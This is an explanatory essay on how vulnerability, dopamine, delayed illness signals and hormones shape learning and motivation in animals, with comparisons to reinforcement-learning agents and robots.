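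The claim about coping is the easiest to test. *Need is All You Need* (2022), co-written by Hartmut Neven of Google, tested it with a neural network that classified pictures of handwritten digits and clothes. What the network recognised could help or harm its condition, which altered how fast it learned. The researchers then kept changing which label belonged to which picture. The vulnerable network adapted better than an ordinary one, and its advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

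The network had no body, though. Its condition was a variable in a program, so the result supports the view that a simulated variable is enough. It is also unclear whether vulnerability itself was what helped. When labels keep changing, a learner benefits from learning faster after a run of mistakes, and a programmer can write that rule directly. To show that vulnerability adds something, an experiment would have to compare the network with one that adjusts its learning rate equally well without being vulnerable.

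Newer work applies the idea to how agents treat each other. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), agents with simulated bodies had to maintain their own energy and could help a partner. They learned to help when the partner's distress worsened their own condition, but not when they could only observe it. This shows that information about a need does not motivate an agent unless it affects the agent's reward. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), which Damasio co-authored, goes further, arguing that being a fragile part of the physical world leads agents to generalise and to care for others. It offers this as a proposal to investigate, not as an experimental result.

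A learning algorithm receives only signals, so if a simulated battery and a real one give the same readings, the agent will learn the same behaviour from both. Animals seem to work this way too. Millidge and colleagues cite experiments in which stimulating certain neurons in the hypothalamus made animals drink within seconds, even though they had already drunk all the water they needed. A false signal of need was enough there, as it was when Mamaligas and colleagues switched on hunger neurons. Real vulnerability explains why evolution gave animals accurate signals, but their brains respond to the signals whether or not the need is real.

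A physical body has one advantage over a simulated variable: it can fail in ways that nobody anticipated. A cracked joint changes how a robot moves even if its designer never considered cracks, while a simulated joint cracks only if somebody programmed it to. But the robot will learn to protect the joint only if the damage affects something that it senses and that its reward depends on. For example, a reward that counts only the parcels sorted today gives the robot no reason to protect a joint that will fail next week.

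## Dopamine's double role in learning and effort

An animal that has estimated the reward a cue predicts must still decide how hard to work for that reward, and must correct the estimate when the outcome arrives. Mammals use dopamine for both. A rise in dopamine can get a rat moving immediately and can also change how it behaves later. Most of this dopamine comes from small clusters of midbrain cells, whose fibres spread through the striatum and parts of the cortex.

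### Learning from surprise

Berke (2018), in *What does dopamine mean?*, recounts how dopamine came to be seen as a learning signal in the 1990s. Researchers had noticed that dopamine cells in monkeys respond to unexpected signs of reward, but often stop responding once the monkeys expect them. The reward prediction error from the breakfast example, $\delta$, behaves in the same way, and learning adds a fraction $\alpha$ of it to the old value:

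$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.5, there is no discounting, and a tone sounds at random moments, followed each time by a food pellet worth 1. On the first trial, the tone means nothing to the rat, so the error is 0 when it sounds and 1 when the pellet arrives. The tone's value then rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the tone raises the rat's expectation from 0 to 0.5, so the error at the tone is 0.5. The pellet brings a further error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the tone's value rises to 0.75. After many trials, the whole error occurs at the tone. If the pellet then fails to arrive, the error is −1.

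Dopamine can turn such an error into learning by changing the connections between cells. In the striatum, a connection strengthens when a signal arrives from another cell, the receiving cell is active, and dopamine is present, all at about the same time. Dopamine can therefore reach many connections but strengthen only those the animal has just used, which is a simple form of credit assignment.

The expectations behind the error can be quite sophisticated. Qü, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning*, trained mice to choose between two ports. One port gave water 75 per cent of the time and the other never did, and they swapped roles without warning after the mouse had collected between 7 and 23 rewards. Suppose a mouse is 90 per cent sure that the left port is the good one, but gets nothing there. A good port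 gives nothing a quarter of the time and a bad one always does, so the mouse's confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.25}{0.9 \times 0.25 + 0.1 \times 1} \approx 0.69$$

A second failure should lower it to 0.36, and the mouse should then try the other side. Real mice took about two and a half trials to switch. Models that update beliefs this way matched dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens better than models that do not. The error signal evidently draws on what the mouse has inferred about its surroundings, not only on a stored value for each port.

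### Willingness to work

Researchers in the 1970s destroyed the dopamine pathways of rats and found that the animals hardly moved. The rats could still swim in cold water, and they ate and seemed to enjoy food placed in their mouths, but they would not exert themselves to get it. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (Heck, Quertemont and Anselme, 2026) describes similar behavior in mice that cannot make dopamine. These mice climb cage walls without difficulty and prefer sugar to plainer food, yet they would starve with food all around them without a daily dose of L-dopa, which the body converts into dopamine.

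Smaller losses of dopamine change what an animal will work for. In one T-shaped maze, hungry rats usually climb a barrier to reach four pellets instead of walking to a single pellet on the other side. After losing dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, they prefer the single pellet. *Neurochemical drivers of effort* describes a similar change in rats that can either press a lever for food they like or eat ordinary chow for free. They give up pressing and eat the chow.

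Poor learning could also explain the rats' change in behavior in the maze. Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, suggest that four pellets might teach these rats only as much as two normally would, and one pellet only as much as half a pellet. The difference between the two sides would then shrink from 3 pellets to 1.5, which might no longer justify the climb.

Changing dopamine at a precise moment gives clearer evidence. Berke's laboratory trained rats to poke their noses into a hole when it lit up, then choose left or right for a chance of a sugar pellet. Stimulating the dopamine cells for half a second as the light came on made idle rats more likely to start that trial, but didn't affect which side they chose on the next one. The same stimulation just after a choice made the rats more likely to repeat that choice on the next trial, but didn't make them start it any sooner.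 A brief pulse of dopamine could therefore affect either motivation or learning, depending on when it came.

### The cost of sloth

Niv and colleagues explain why expected reward should affect effort at all. Suppose a rat takes $\tau$ seconds over an action. Hurrying uses energy, and they assume that this costs $C_v/\tau$, so halving the time doubles the cost. But a slow rat also loses something, because while it is busy it cannot collect other rewards. If it earns $\bar R$ per second on average, an action that lasts $\tau$ seconds costs it $\bar R\tau$ in missed reward. The total is

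$$\frac{C_v}{\tau} + \bar R\,\tau, \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \qquad \tau^* = \sqrt{\frac{C_v}{\bar R}}$$

If $C_v$ is 4, the rat should take 4 seconds when it earns 0.25 per second and 2 seconds when it earns 1 per second.

A higher average reward therefore speeds up every action, including actions unrelated to the reward. This would explain why hungry rats do everything faster. Food is worth more to a hungry rat, so it should finish grooming quickly and return to the lever.

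Niv and colleagues proposed that the steady background level of dopamine, or tonic dopamine, signals the average reward, while brief bursts signal prediction errors. To simulate a loss of dopamine, they cut the average reward signal by 60 per cent. According to the formula, each lever press then takes about 1.6 times as long. The simulated rats pressed far less than normal when a pellet required 16 presses, as real rats with dopamine loss do when food requires many presses. When every press brought a pellet, the difference was small because the rats spent most of the session eating.

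The learning signal and the average reward are also related mathematically. Without discounting, adding up the errors over a long period cancels the values and leaves only the rewards. In the example with the tone, the errors add up to one pellet on each trial (0 + 1 on the first, 0.5 + 0.5 on the second). *Safety out of control* points out that the brain might therefore only need to average the dopamine bursts to estimate the average reward. Dopamine that lingers between cells after each burst could do this automatically. But this average would rise too late for an animal that has just become hungry, which should speed up before it has collected any food. Niv and colleagues therefore expected the brain to control the background dopamine level partly by other means.

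Experiments on people have had mixed results. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes a study in which people responded faster when rewards had been more plentiful, and L-dopa strengthened this effect. But *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016) found that changing people's dopamine altered their vigour regardless of how much reward they would miss by being slow.

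Results from a task that rewards waiting are harder to reconcile with the proposal. In *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements*, mice tended to lose rewards if they licked too early. Their baseline dopamine signals were lower when they were earning more. This makes sense if dopamine prompts action, but not if it simply tracks average reward.

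### Release without firing

Berke's laboratory also found reason to doubt that a separate slow signal exists. When the researchers sampled dopamine in the nucleus accumbens once a minute, it rose and fell with the reward rate, as Niv and colleagues would expect. Faster measurements showed large changes within each trial. Dopamine rose with each step towards the food, peaked as the rat reached it, and dropped while the rat ate, closely following the value of the rat's situation from moment to moment. That value is higher when rewards are frequent, so dopamine averaged over a minute looks like a slow signal of the reward rate.

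The firing of dopamine cells, however, resembles prediction errors rather than values. Mohebi, Pettibone and colleagues (2019), in *Dissociable dopamine dynamics for learning and motivation*, therefore compared firing and release in the same task. They recorded 27 identified dopamine cells in the midbrain. Their average firing rate, about eight times a second, did not change when rewards became more or less frequent. Yet dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens rose with the reward rate. It also rose as the rats approached the starting hole or the food, without a matching increase in firing. An unexpected click that signalled food increased both firing and release.

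Mohebi and colleagues conclude that bursts of firing by dopamine cells broadcast a learning signal, while local mechanisms adjust dopamine release to suit motivation. They can do this because dopamine fibres have receptors for other chemical messengers. The amygdala, for example, can change dopamine release in the accumbens even after a drug has silenced the midbrain region that contains the dopamine cells. *Accumbens cholinergic interneurons dynamically promote dopamine release and enable motivation* (Mohebi, Collins and colleagues, 2023) identifies nearby cells that release the messenger acetylcholine as another source of local control.

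The sample had only 27 cells, so dopamine cells that nobody recorded might carry the motivational signal. Mohebi and colleagues could not rule this out, though they knew of no study in which the firing of dopamine cells followed value. The sample almost certainly included some cells that send fibres to the accumbens core, because a tracer showed that at least 21 per cent of the dopamine cells in the recording area do.

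Fast changes in dopamine may also matter more for starting an action than for performing it. Liu, Melani and colleagues (2025), in *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations do not specify the vigor of ongoing actions*, found that brief changes in striatal dopamine were neither necessary nor sufficient to set the vigour of a mouse's forelimb movements. In Berke's laboratory, stimulation made rats set off sooner but not travel faster. *Rapid dopaminergic signatures in movement* offers a possible counterexample. It reports that prediction errors can change the speed of people's arms in the middle of a reach, but the experiment measured only movement, so dopamine's role is an inference.

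### Surprises without reward

Dopamine also responds to prediction errors unrelated to reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, presented rats with pairs of neutral cues. Cue A always came before B, and C before D, with no food in either case. At first, every cue produced a peak of dopamine, and the peaks shrank as the cues became familiar. The peaks for B and D, which the rats could predict, shrank faster and further.

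The researchers then reversed the order in another group of rats, so that B and D came without warning. The dopamine peaks to B and D returned immediately, although the rats had met both cues many times. The peaks also returned when the researchers swapped the pairs, presenting D after A and B after C. Dopamine therefore depended on whether a particular cue had predicted another, not only on novelty. In the main experiment, the rats later learned that B signalled food, and then went to the food port more during A than during C. They had evidently learned which cue led to which before any cue had value.

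This extends the overlap of learning and motivation to the world model, because dopamine both gets a rat to work for food and signals errors in the rat's knowledge of neutral events. The recordings do not show that the rats needed this dopamine to learn the pairs, but Costa and colleagues cite earlier evidence that briefly stimulating or silencing dopamine cells can influence such learning.

The dopamine signal also differs between regions. In *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues (2026) recorded dopamine in four brain regions at once in each of seven mice. In the dorsal striatum and the nucleus accumbens, unexpected water raised dopamine more than expected water did, and withholding expected water lowered it. In the medial prefrontal cortex and part of the amygdala, expectation had no clear effect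 on the response to water, and withholding expected water raised dopamine.

The air puff raised dopamine in all four regions, although a prediction error for reward should be negative for something so unpleasant. Bouchard and colleagues account for this by treating each response as a weighted sum,

$$\text{dopamine response} = \beta_R R + \beta_S S$$

where $R$ is the reward prediction error and $S$ the physical intensity of the stimulus. The striatal regions gave more weight to $R$, and the cortex and amygdala to $S$. This analysis assumes that an air puff is a stronger stimulus than a drop of water, which seems reasonable but is hard to establish across different senses. The speed of the signal varies too. Wei, Mohebi and Berke (2021) found that dopamine in rats changes fastest in the dorsolateral striatum and slowest in the ventral striatum, which includes the accumbens.

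### One quantity or several?

Part of the disagreement over what dopamine represents comes from how researchers measure it. Suppose dopamine follows value, and a click tells a rat it will certainly get a reward worth 1. If the value was 0.25 before the click, dopamine rises by 0.75. If the value was already 0.75, dopamine rises by only 0.25. Dopamine reaches the same level both times, but analyses of rapid measurements usually subtract the level from earlier in the trial. This leaves a large response to a surprising reward and a small response to an expected one, which is the pattern a prediction error would produce.

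A single quantity might therefore serve both purposes. The level of dopamine could influence whether an animal acts, and sudden changes in the level could drive learning. Berke considers this plausible but somewhat redundant, because the firing of dopamine cells already provides an error signal.

Schultz (2019) argues in *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* that dopamine bursts signal reward prediction errors and drive learning in both neurons and behaviour. Heck and colleagues think that dopamine mainly makes cues attractive. When a lever predicts food, some rats nibble the lever and others go to the food dish. Both groups learn the connection equally well, but the dopamine response shifts from the food to the lever only in the rats that nibble the lever. If dopamine signalled only prediction errors, the response should shift in both groups. *Dopamine dynamics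 during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance* gives prediction errors no role and attributes dopamine cell activity to changes in how mice move as they learn.

Berke proposes a common meaning for dopamine's effects on present behaviour, which is that dopamine signals to each part of the striatum whether a limited resource is worth spending. The resource would be energy for movement in the dorsolateral part, attention in the dorsomedial part, and time in the accumbens. This fits the experiments on effort well, but it doesn't explain why dopamine should depend on which neutral cue came before another. The evidence currently favours the view that dopamine reflects several related quantities, because steady progress towards food, an unpredicted neutral cue and a puff of air can all raise it, and neither value nor reward prediction error explains all three.

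### Why use the same chemical?

Learning and effort may share dopamine because both depend on an estimate of how good things are. An unexpected sign of food is a reason to remember what led to it and to hurry. In *Dissociable cost and benefit encoding of future rewards by mesolimbic dopamine*, Gan, Walton and Phillips found that dopamine release in the rat nucleus accumbens reflects the expected benefit of an action, but not the effort it requires unless that effort is unusually low. This lends the idea some support, because it means the "effort signal" is largely an estimate of reward, which learning also needs.

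But learning and motivation often require different numbers. A rat whose approach to food is going exactly as expected has nothing to learn, but it still has good reason to keep going. Costa's rats had something to learn about cues even when those cues gave them no reason to work. Two processes can also use the same estimate without using the same chemical, just as a shop manager can use the same sales figures for accounts and staffing but send separate messages to the accountant and the staff.

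Using dopamine for both learning and motivation might also save wiring and genetic instructions, as broadcast signals can. The bursts fit this explanation, because most of the cells Mohebi and colleagues recorded responded to the same important events. Local control of release fits it less well, because each region would need extra machinery to adjust its own dopamine, which would offset some of the saving.

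Cells that receive dopamine also need a way to distinguish a rise that should change their connections from one that should affect only their present activity. Berke suggests that acetylcholine provides it. When an unexpected cue triggers a burst of dopamine, the cells that release acetylcholine stop firing for about 150 milliseconds. Acetylcholine normally suppresses lasting changes in connections, so this pause could briefly allow learning. At other times, dopamine would mainly alter how readily the receiving cells fire. Berke calls the idea speculative and incomplete. The acetylcholine cells also help control dopamine release, and it is unclear how they could do that while also controlling when learning occurs. If he is right, the brain needs this mechanism only because it uses dopamine for both learning and motivation.

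The remaining explanation is that evolution reused an old movement signal. Cisek's account supports this, since it holds that dopamine guided foraging long before early vertebrates used bursts of it for learning. But fruit flies also learn which odours to approach or avoid through dopamine signals to the mushroom body, so either dopamine acquired a role in learning twice, or that role is much older than vertebrates. Evolutionary history is still the best explanation for why learning and motivation both use dopamine in particular. The signals for the two are often similar because they draw on a shared estimate, which explains why reusing dopamine worked well enough to last.

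### A machine with two variables

An artificial agent can keep its learning error and its effort setting in separate variables. *Tamping Ramping* describes models that choose both an action and how long to take over it, with the aim of earning the highest average reward. Such an agent can update its average after each second with

$$\bar R \leftarrow \bar R + \eta\,(r - \bar R)$$

where $r$ is the net reward in that second and $\eta$ is a small fraction, and then use $\bar R$ to set its speed. Its learning error for an action that takes $\tau$ seconds is

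$$\delta = r - \frac{C_v}{\tau} - \bar R\,\tau + V(s') - V(s)$$

where $r$ is now the reward from the whole action. The average reward appears in the learning error too, because a good result counts for less if the agent could have earned as much elsewhere in the same time. The variables are separate, but information still has to pass between them. A parcel-sorting robot on a busy day could raise $\bar R$ and work faster while its learning error stayed at 0, because everything was going as expected.

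A learner that kept learning and motivation separate would lose little, though it might miss a useful interaction between effort and learning. *Dopamine D2-receptor blockade in humans disrupts the effect of effort on learning* proposes that hard work helps people learn more quickly about a rise in the reward rate, and reports that blocking one type of dopamine receptor disrupts this effect. An engineer could get the same result by making the learning rate depend on effort, but she would have to know that this was useful. In an animal, the interaction may arise because dopamine is involved in both, without any separate mechanism.

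Separate variables for learning and effort would also make waiting easier. Animals find it hard to hold still for a reward, even when moving means losing it. Lloyd and Dayan, in *Reframing dopamine*, note that this tendency to move sometimes coincides with dopamine release in the accumbens, and suggest that the brain may suppress the tendency by controlling dopamine directly. A robot with separate variables could expect a large reward and keep its effort setting at zero until it was time to act.

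Using one signal for both learning and effort also risks reinforcing the wrong actions. Suppose an engineer raises a robot's signal by 0.5 to make it hurry with a late order. Unless the learning rule can ignore the increase, it will count as a better result than expected and reinforce whatever the robot has just done, such as dropping a parcel.

### Addiction and Parkinson's disease

Addictive drugs exploit this weakness because they all increase dopamine release in the striatum. If every dose produced an error of at least 1, however much the user expected, a learning rate of 0.5 would raise the value of the drug's cues by at least 0.5 each time, and that value would grow without limit. Real addiction is more complicated. In the account Heck and colleagues favour, repeated use makes the dopamine system more sensitive, so cues can trigger craving long after withdrawal has ended. Rats that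 nibble the lever are more prone to this than those that go to the food dish.

An agent with separate variables for learning and motivation could still learn a false value from anything that directly changed its learning error. But in the brain, the dopamine surge caused by a drug can both teach a false value and drive the search for the drug right away.

Parkinson's disease leaves patients short of dopamine. *Computational Modeling of Parkinson's Disease Across Scales* reports that they act as if they underestimate how much reward they lose by taking longer, and move slowly even when moving faster would earn them more. If their brains registered a quarter of the true average reward, they would take twice as long over each action, according to the formula for the best speed. Some patients who can barely move will get up and run when a fire alarm sounds, so the disease has not destroyed their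 ability to move quickly.

Drugs that mimic dopamine relieve many effects of dopamine loss, although Niv and colleagues think they probably do not fully restore bursts of dopamine. This fits Liu's finding that vigorous movement does not depend on rapid changes in dopamine. Such movement may need enough dopamine, while learning needs it at the right moment.

The shortage may also damage what patients have already learned. Berke describes evidence that the brain treats a lack of dopamine as a constant negative error. With a learning rate of 0.5, an error of −0.1 on every attempt would lower an action's value from 1 to 0 in 20 attempts, even if the action still worked. A robot with separate variables for learning and effort would also slow down if its effort setting failed, but it would keep what it had learned about which actions work.

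## Signals from the gut and hormones

Dopamine in the striatum strengthens only the connections an animal has just used. This works when a rat presses a lever and gets a pellet a second later, but not when an animal eats something poisonous and falls ill hours later. By then the cells that responded to the food are quiet, and the animal has drunk water, slept and heard noises, so it is much harder to learn what caused the illness. Animals are still very good at this when the outcome is an upset stomach. In *A molecular mechanism underlying gustatory memory trace for an association in the insular cortex*, rats drank saccharin for the first time and later received an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. They learned to avoid saccharin when the injection came up to 8 hours after the drink, but not when it came after 20 hours.

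### Blaming the taste

The psychologist John Garcia came across this kind of learning in the 1950s while studying low doses of radiation. According to *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015), Garcia's rats drank less in the radiation chamber than in their home cages. The chamber had plastic bottles and the cages had glass ones, so the water may have tasted slightly different. When Garcia added saccharin to the water in the chamber, the rats drank much less of it.

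In 1966 Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise at every lick. Some rats then became ill, and others received a foot shock. When the researchers tested the cues separately, the rats that had been ill mainly avoided the sweet taste, and the shocked rats mainly avoided the light and noise. Tastes being easier to learn about, or illness being a stronger punishment, cannot explain the difference, because either would predict the same preference in both groups. Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper. His team repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste, and rats again connected illness only with taste.

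These experiments had no control groups, and illness might have made the rats wary of every taste for a while. Domjan and Van Miller found that illness does have this effect, but it disappears within six hours. They then gave every trained rat both an illness and a shock, a day apart, and paired the cue with only one of them. After a single pairing, rats almost completely avoided a taste that had preceded illness or a light that had preceded a shock. They learned nothing when a taste preceded a shock or a light preceded illness. Experience of eating probably doesn't explain this, because even day-old rats connect illness with taste and shock with texture.

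### How illness brings back a flavour

Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, studied how the brain connects a flavour with later illness. They gave mice a sweetened grape drink (Kool-Aid), which was new to some of the mice and which the others had drunk on each of the previous four days. Half an hour later, the researchers injected lithium chloride to make the mice ill. Two days after that, the mice could choose between the drink and water. Those for which the flavour had been new avoided it, while those already familiar with it still preferred it to water.

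The researchers looked for a place in the brain where signals about flavour and illness could converge. They measured FOS, a protein that neurons make when they are active, in mice that had just drunk the Kool-Aid, mice that were ill, and mice that were tasting the drink again days later. Only a network of 12 regions in the amygdala responded more to the new flavour than to the familiar one at all three stages.

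Illness signals from the gut reach this network through the parabrachial nucleus, a structure in the hindbrain. Some of its cells, the CGRP neurons (named after a peptide they produce), send fibres straight to the central amygdala. Zimmerman and colleagues tested whether activity in these neurons could substitute for illness. They made the neurons sensitive to light and, starting about 30 minutes after the mice drank, activated them in short bursts for 45 minutes. The six mice that had drunk a new flavour learned to avoid it, although nothing had upset their stomachs, while the six that had drunk a familiar flavour did not.

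Activating only the fibres that end in the central amygdala also produced an aversion to a new flavour. Inhibiting those fibres during real illness weakened the aversion but did not eliminate it, so the CGRP neurons must also act through other routes.

The researchers then recorded from individual cells in the central amygdala. The new flavour activated 34 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent for water and, in a separate experiment, 17 per cent for a familiar flavour. Almost all of the cells became less active once the mice stopped drinking, which suggests they did not bridge the delay by continuing to fire. When the researchers switched on the CGRP neurons half an hour later, the cells for the new flavour became active again, while the cells for water changed little. The researchers had already moved the mice to a different chamber, so the surroundings were not reminding them of the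 drink. Real illness had the same effect on the cells, but not in mice without CGRP neurons, which also learned less well.

When the mice tasted the flavour again the next day, the cells that the CGRP neurons had activated most strongly responded more than before. Without illness, the amygdala's response to a flavour faded over a few days until it resembled the response to water. A harmless flavour thus loses the response that would let the brain link it specifically to a later illness.

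Researchers know less about how the right cells stay ready for half an hour. Timothy Behrens, a neuroscientist at Oxford, points out in The Transmitter's *‘It must be something I ate’ is hard-wired into the brain* that the cells don't stay active long enough to bridge the gap themselves. Zimmerman and colleagues found that a new flavour raises the activity of an enzyme, protein kinase A, in the central amygdala for tens of seconds, while a familiar flavour barely does. The enzyme can start slower changes that make cells easier to activate. Fleming, Pauli and colleagues (2026) propose another candidate, acetylcholine, in *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning*. Cells in the parabrachial nucleus release acetylcholine into the central amygdala both when a mouse drinks something new and when the mouse later feels ill, and mice learn the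 aversion less well without this supply.

The CGRP neurons also respond to more than illness. Jarvie, Ravi and colleagues (2025), in *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety*, found that 23 per cent of them responded within seconds when mice drank a liquid food. Lithium chloride activated 43 per cent, but only 4 per cent responded to both. Silencing the CGRP neurons only while mice drank a new sweetener blocked the aversion, even though the mice still became ill afterwards. Zimmerman's light probably activated both kinds of cell, so it did not imitate illness alone. His experiments also did not establish that reactivating the flavour cells causes the aversion. His team was still testing this when The Transmitter reported on the work.

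### Does a long delay need a special mechanism?

Flavour aversion might be a specialised ability that evolved to deal with poison, or it might follow the ordinary rules of learning with unusual stimuli. The review *Classical Conditioning* describes both positions. *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* defends the second, arguing that brains keep a time-stamped record of events and look back through it when something important happens. What matters is then how long the delay is compared with the usual time between such outcomes. Suppose that a rat has lived for 60 days without nausea and feels sick 4 hours after tasting a new flavour. The ratio of the two times, $\iota$, is 1,440 hours to 4 hours, or 360. For a single outcome, the paper's measure of evidence is

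$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\ln \iota + \frac{1}{\iota} - 1\right) \approx 2.4$$

By the paper's method, a coincidence this close would happen about 3 per cent of the time, so a rat could reasonably learn from one illness. The theory can also explain why rats blame new flavours. A rat that drinks the same flavour every day will have drunk it shortly before any illness, so this is weak evidence that the flavour was the cause.

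Some experiments on other kinds of learning support this view. In one that the paper describes, rats learned to press a lever after a single press brought food 16 minutes later. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a tone. The mice needed 94 pairings on average when trials were about a minute apart but only 8.8 when they were ten minutes apart, so both groups learned after about the same total time. Burke and colleagues explain this with a model in which a reward prompts the brain to look back for its cause. In such models, according to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, the memory of an earlier event fades more slowly when rewards are further apart. The brain could then link an outcome as rare as poisoning to something that happened a very long time before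 it.

But the tones in Burke's experiment came only about a second before the reward, and Domjan notes that nobody has found learning over delays of 4 to 6 hours outside taste aversion. Relative timing also doesn't explain why Garcia's rats associated nausea with a new flavour rather than a new sound, since either one 4 hours before the nausea would have the same ratio. General rules may explain much of the delay and the suspicion of new things, but the animal still seems to need an inborn expectation that illness comes from food.

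### How a machine could find the cause

Reinforcement learning has a simple method for short delays, the eligibility trace. Every event leaves a trace that shrinks over time, and a later error changes what the agent has learned about each event in proportion to what remains of its trace:

$$e_i \leftarrow \lambda e_i + x_i, \qquad \Delta w_i = \alpha\,\delta\,e_i$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 when event $i$ happens and 0 otherwise, $e_i$ is its trace, $w_i$ is its learned weight, and $\lambda$ is the fraction of the trace that survives each step. If 99 per cent survives each second, almost nothing is left after half an hour. A slower decay preserves the trace of the right event, but also the traces of everything since. Suppose that a boy tries a new juice, eats his usual biscuits 20 minutes later, hears the doorbell after another 9 minutes and is sick a minute after that. If traces halve every 30 minutes,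 the juice has a trace of 0.50, the biscuits 0.79 and the doorbell 0.98, so the method would put the most blame on the doorbell.

A simple built-in assumption corrects this. If the learning rule excludes sounds when the outcome is nausea and multiplies the trace of each familiar food by 0.1, the scores become 0.50 for the juice, 0.08 for the biscuits and 0 for the doorbell.

An artificial agent can also store its experience and train on it again later, which engineers call experience replay. A stored record of the juice is as clear after eight hours as after one second, so the delay itself is no longer a problem, but the agent still has to choose which part of the record to learn from. The reactivation in Zimmerman's mice resembles a very selective kind of replay, in which the illness itself triggers the memory of its likely cause.

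With a learned causal model, an agent can estimate how likely each event was to cause the outcome. This can make a separate rule about new foods unnecessary. Suppose that one new food in 20 is poisonous, and that a poisonous food causes illness four times out of five. After four meals without illness, the chance that the food is poisonous drops from 5 per cent to less than 0.01 per cent, because

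$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.2^4}{0.05 \times 0.2^4 + 0.95} \approx 0.00008$$

The agent would therefore suspect the new food simply because it has counted safe meals. But this calculation requires it to already treat foods as possible causes of illness. An agent that considered every recent event would have to learn from repeated poisonings that food was the cause. If nine other events came before the first illness, and each has an even chance of also preceding any later one, it would take four more illnesses to bring the expected number of harmless events still under suspicion below one, and a mouse may not survive that many.

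So a built-in assumption is most useful when failures are rare and dangerous and the agent can't test its suspicions safely. Engineers can often avoid these conditions by pooling the records of a thousand robots, so that a failure each robot has once in its life becomes common in the shared data. They can also test a suspected cause in a simulation or on one cheap machine. Even then, a good starting assumption saves time, which is why programmers whose server has crashed usually look first at the latest change to its software.

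Assumptions like these also cause mistakes. Zimmerman's mice kept drinking a familiar flavour after it was followed by illness, which would be dangerous if a usual food had gone bad. Chemotherapy patients can develop an aversion to something they ate before treatment, even when they know the drugs caused the nausea. An engineered agent should be able to drop such an aversion once it knows the real cause.

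### Hormones as broadcasts

CGRP neurons have fibres that lead to particular parts of the brain, whereas a hormone travels in the blood and can affect any cell it reaches that has a suitable receptor. Neuropeptides, small chains of amino acids that neurons release, can also drift beyond the nearest cell. The same hormone or neuropeptide can have different effects in different places because each cell's receptors and internal chemistry determine how it responds.

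Such signals suit conditions that affect the whole body and change slowly. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, note that puberty and body fat change the strengths of competing inborn drives. They compare this to changing a variable in a program, and learning in the cortex to adjusting the many weights of a neural network. A change in hormones can thus alter an animal's priorities without erasing what it knows.

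Ghrelin, a hormone that the stomach releases mainly before meals, affects both appetite and memory. It increases appetite by acting on the hypothalamus, and nine healthy volunteers ate 28 per cent more at a buffet during an infusion of ghrelin than during one of salt water. Ghrelin also enters the hippocampus, where it promotes new connections between neurons. Mice without the gene for ghrelin have fewer of these connections and have trouble recognising objects they have seen before. Ghrelin injections quickly reverse both effects.

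A better memory for places could help a hungry animal find food, but recognising objects has no obvious connection with hunger. The hippocampus may have come to rely on a hormone only because it was always available, like the imaginary memory circuit that came to depend on a hormone released at meals. The mouse experiments cannot distinguish this kind of dependence from a useful link.

GLP-1 (glucagon-like peptide-1) is harder to describe as a single broadcast, because the body uses it in two partly separate systems. Cells in the intestine release it after a meal, and it helps the pancreas release insulin. Enzymes in the blood destroy most of it within minutes, so little of it reaches the brain. Neurons in the hindbrain make their own GLP-1 and send it to the hypothalamus and other regions. GLP-1 also affects learning. Mice without its receptor learn poorly, and restoring the receptor in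 the hippocampus corrects the deficit. Since the treatment is local, this effect does not depend on a change in the animal's appetite.

Drugs that imitate GLP-1, such as semaglutide, last far longer than the natural hormone. They reduce appetite and may reduce other cravings. In a 2025 trial, 48 people with alcohol use disorder took either a low dose of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. Those on semaglutide reported less craving and drank less on the days they drank, but they did not have fewer drinking days. The drug may act on circuits that respond to both food and alcohol, but the trial did not show where in the brain it worked.

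These drugs may also produce some of their effects by making people feel ill. When Jarvie and colleagues gave mice a drug that activates the GLP-1 receptor, at doses stronger than the natural signal, many CGRP neurons responded. Infusing about a moderate meal's worth of liquid food into the stomach activated only 10 per cent of these neurons, not significantly more than the 6 per cent that responded to salt water. A larger dose of pure fat activated 36 per cent, and mice came to like a flavour less if the fat followed it. A strong artificial signal can therefore cause something closer to sickness than to fullness, so its effects are a poor guide to what GLP-1 does after an ordinary meal.

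### A shared state or an old habit?

An animal that is short of food has to change many things together: it should look for food, use less energy on growth and perhaps learn differently. If each part of the body estimated the shortage separately, one might save energy while another wasted it. A shared signal prevents such conflicts, and a new organ can respond to it without new nerve connections. But one false signal can cause the wrong response in many processes, as when semaglutide reduces appetite in someone who has not eaten.

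Evolutionary history may also explain why these signals are chemicals. *Trichoplax adhaerens*, a flat sea animal about a millimetre across, has no neurons or gut. It glides on beating hairs and stops when it finds algae to digest. Cells near its edge appear to detect the algae and release peptides that halt the hairs across its whole body. Chemical signals can therefore coordinate feeding without a nervous system, and they probably did so before neurons evolved. If so, early neurons could use the existing chemical signals to report the state of the body. This would help explain why the gut and the brain share so many signalling molecules.

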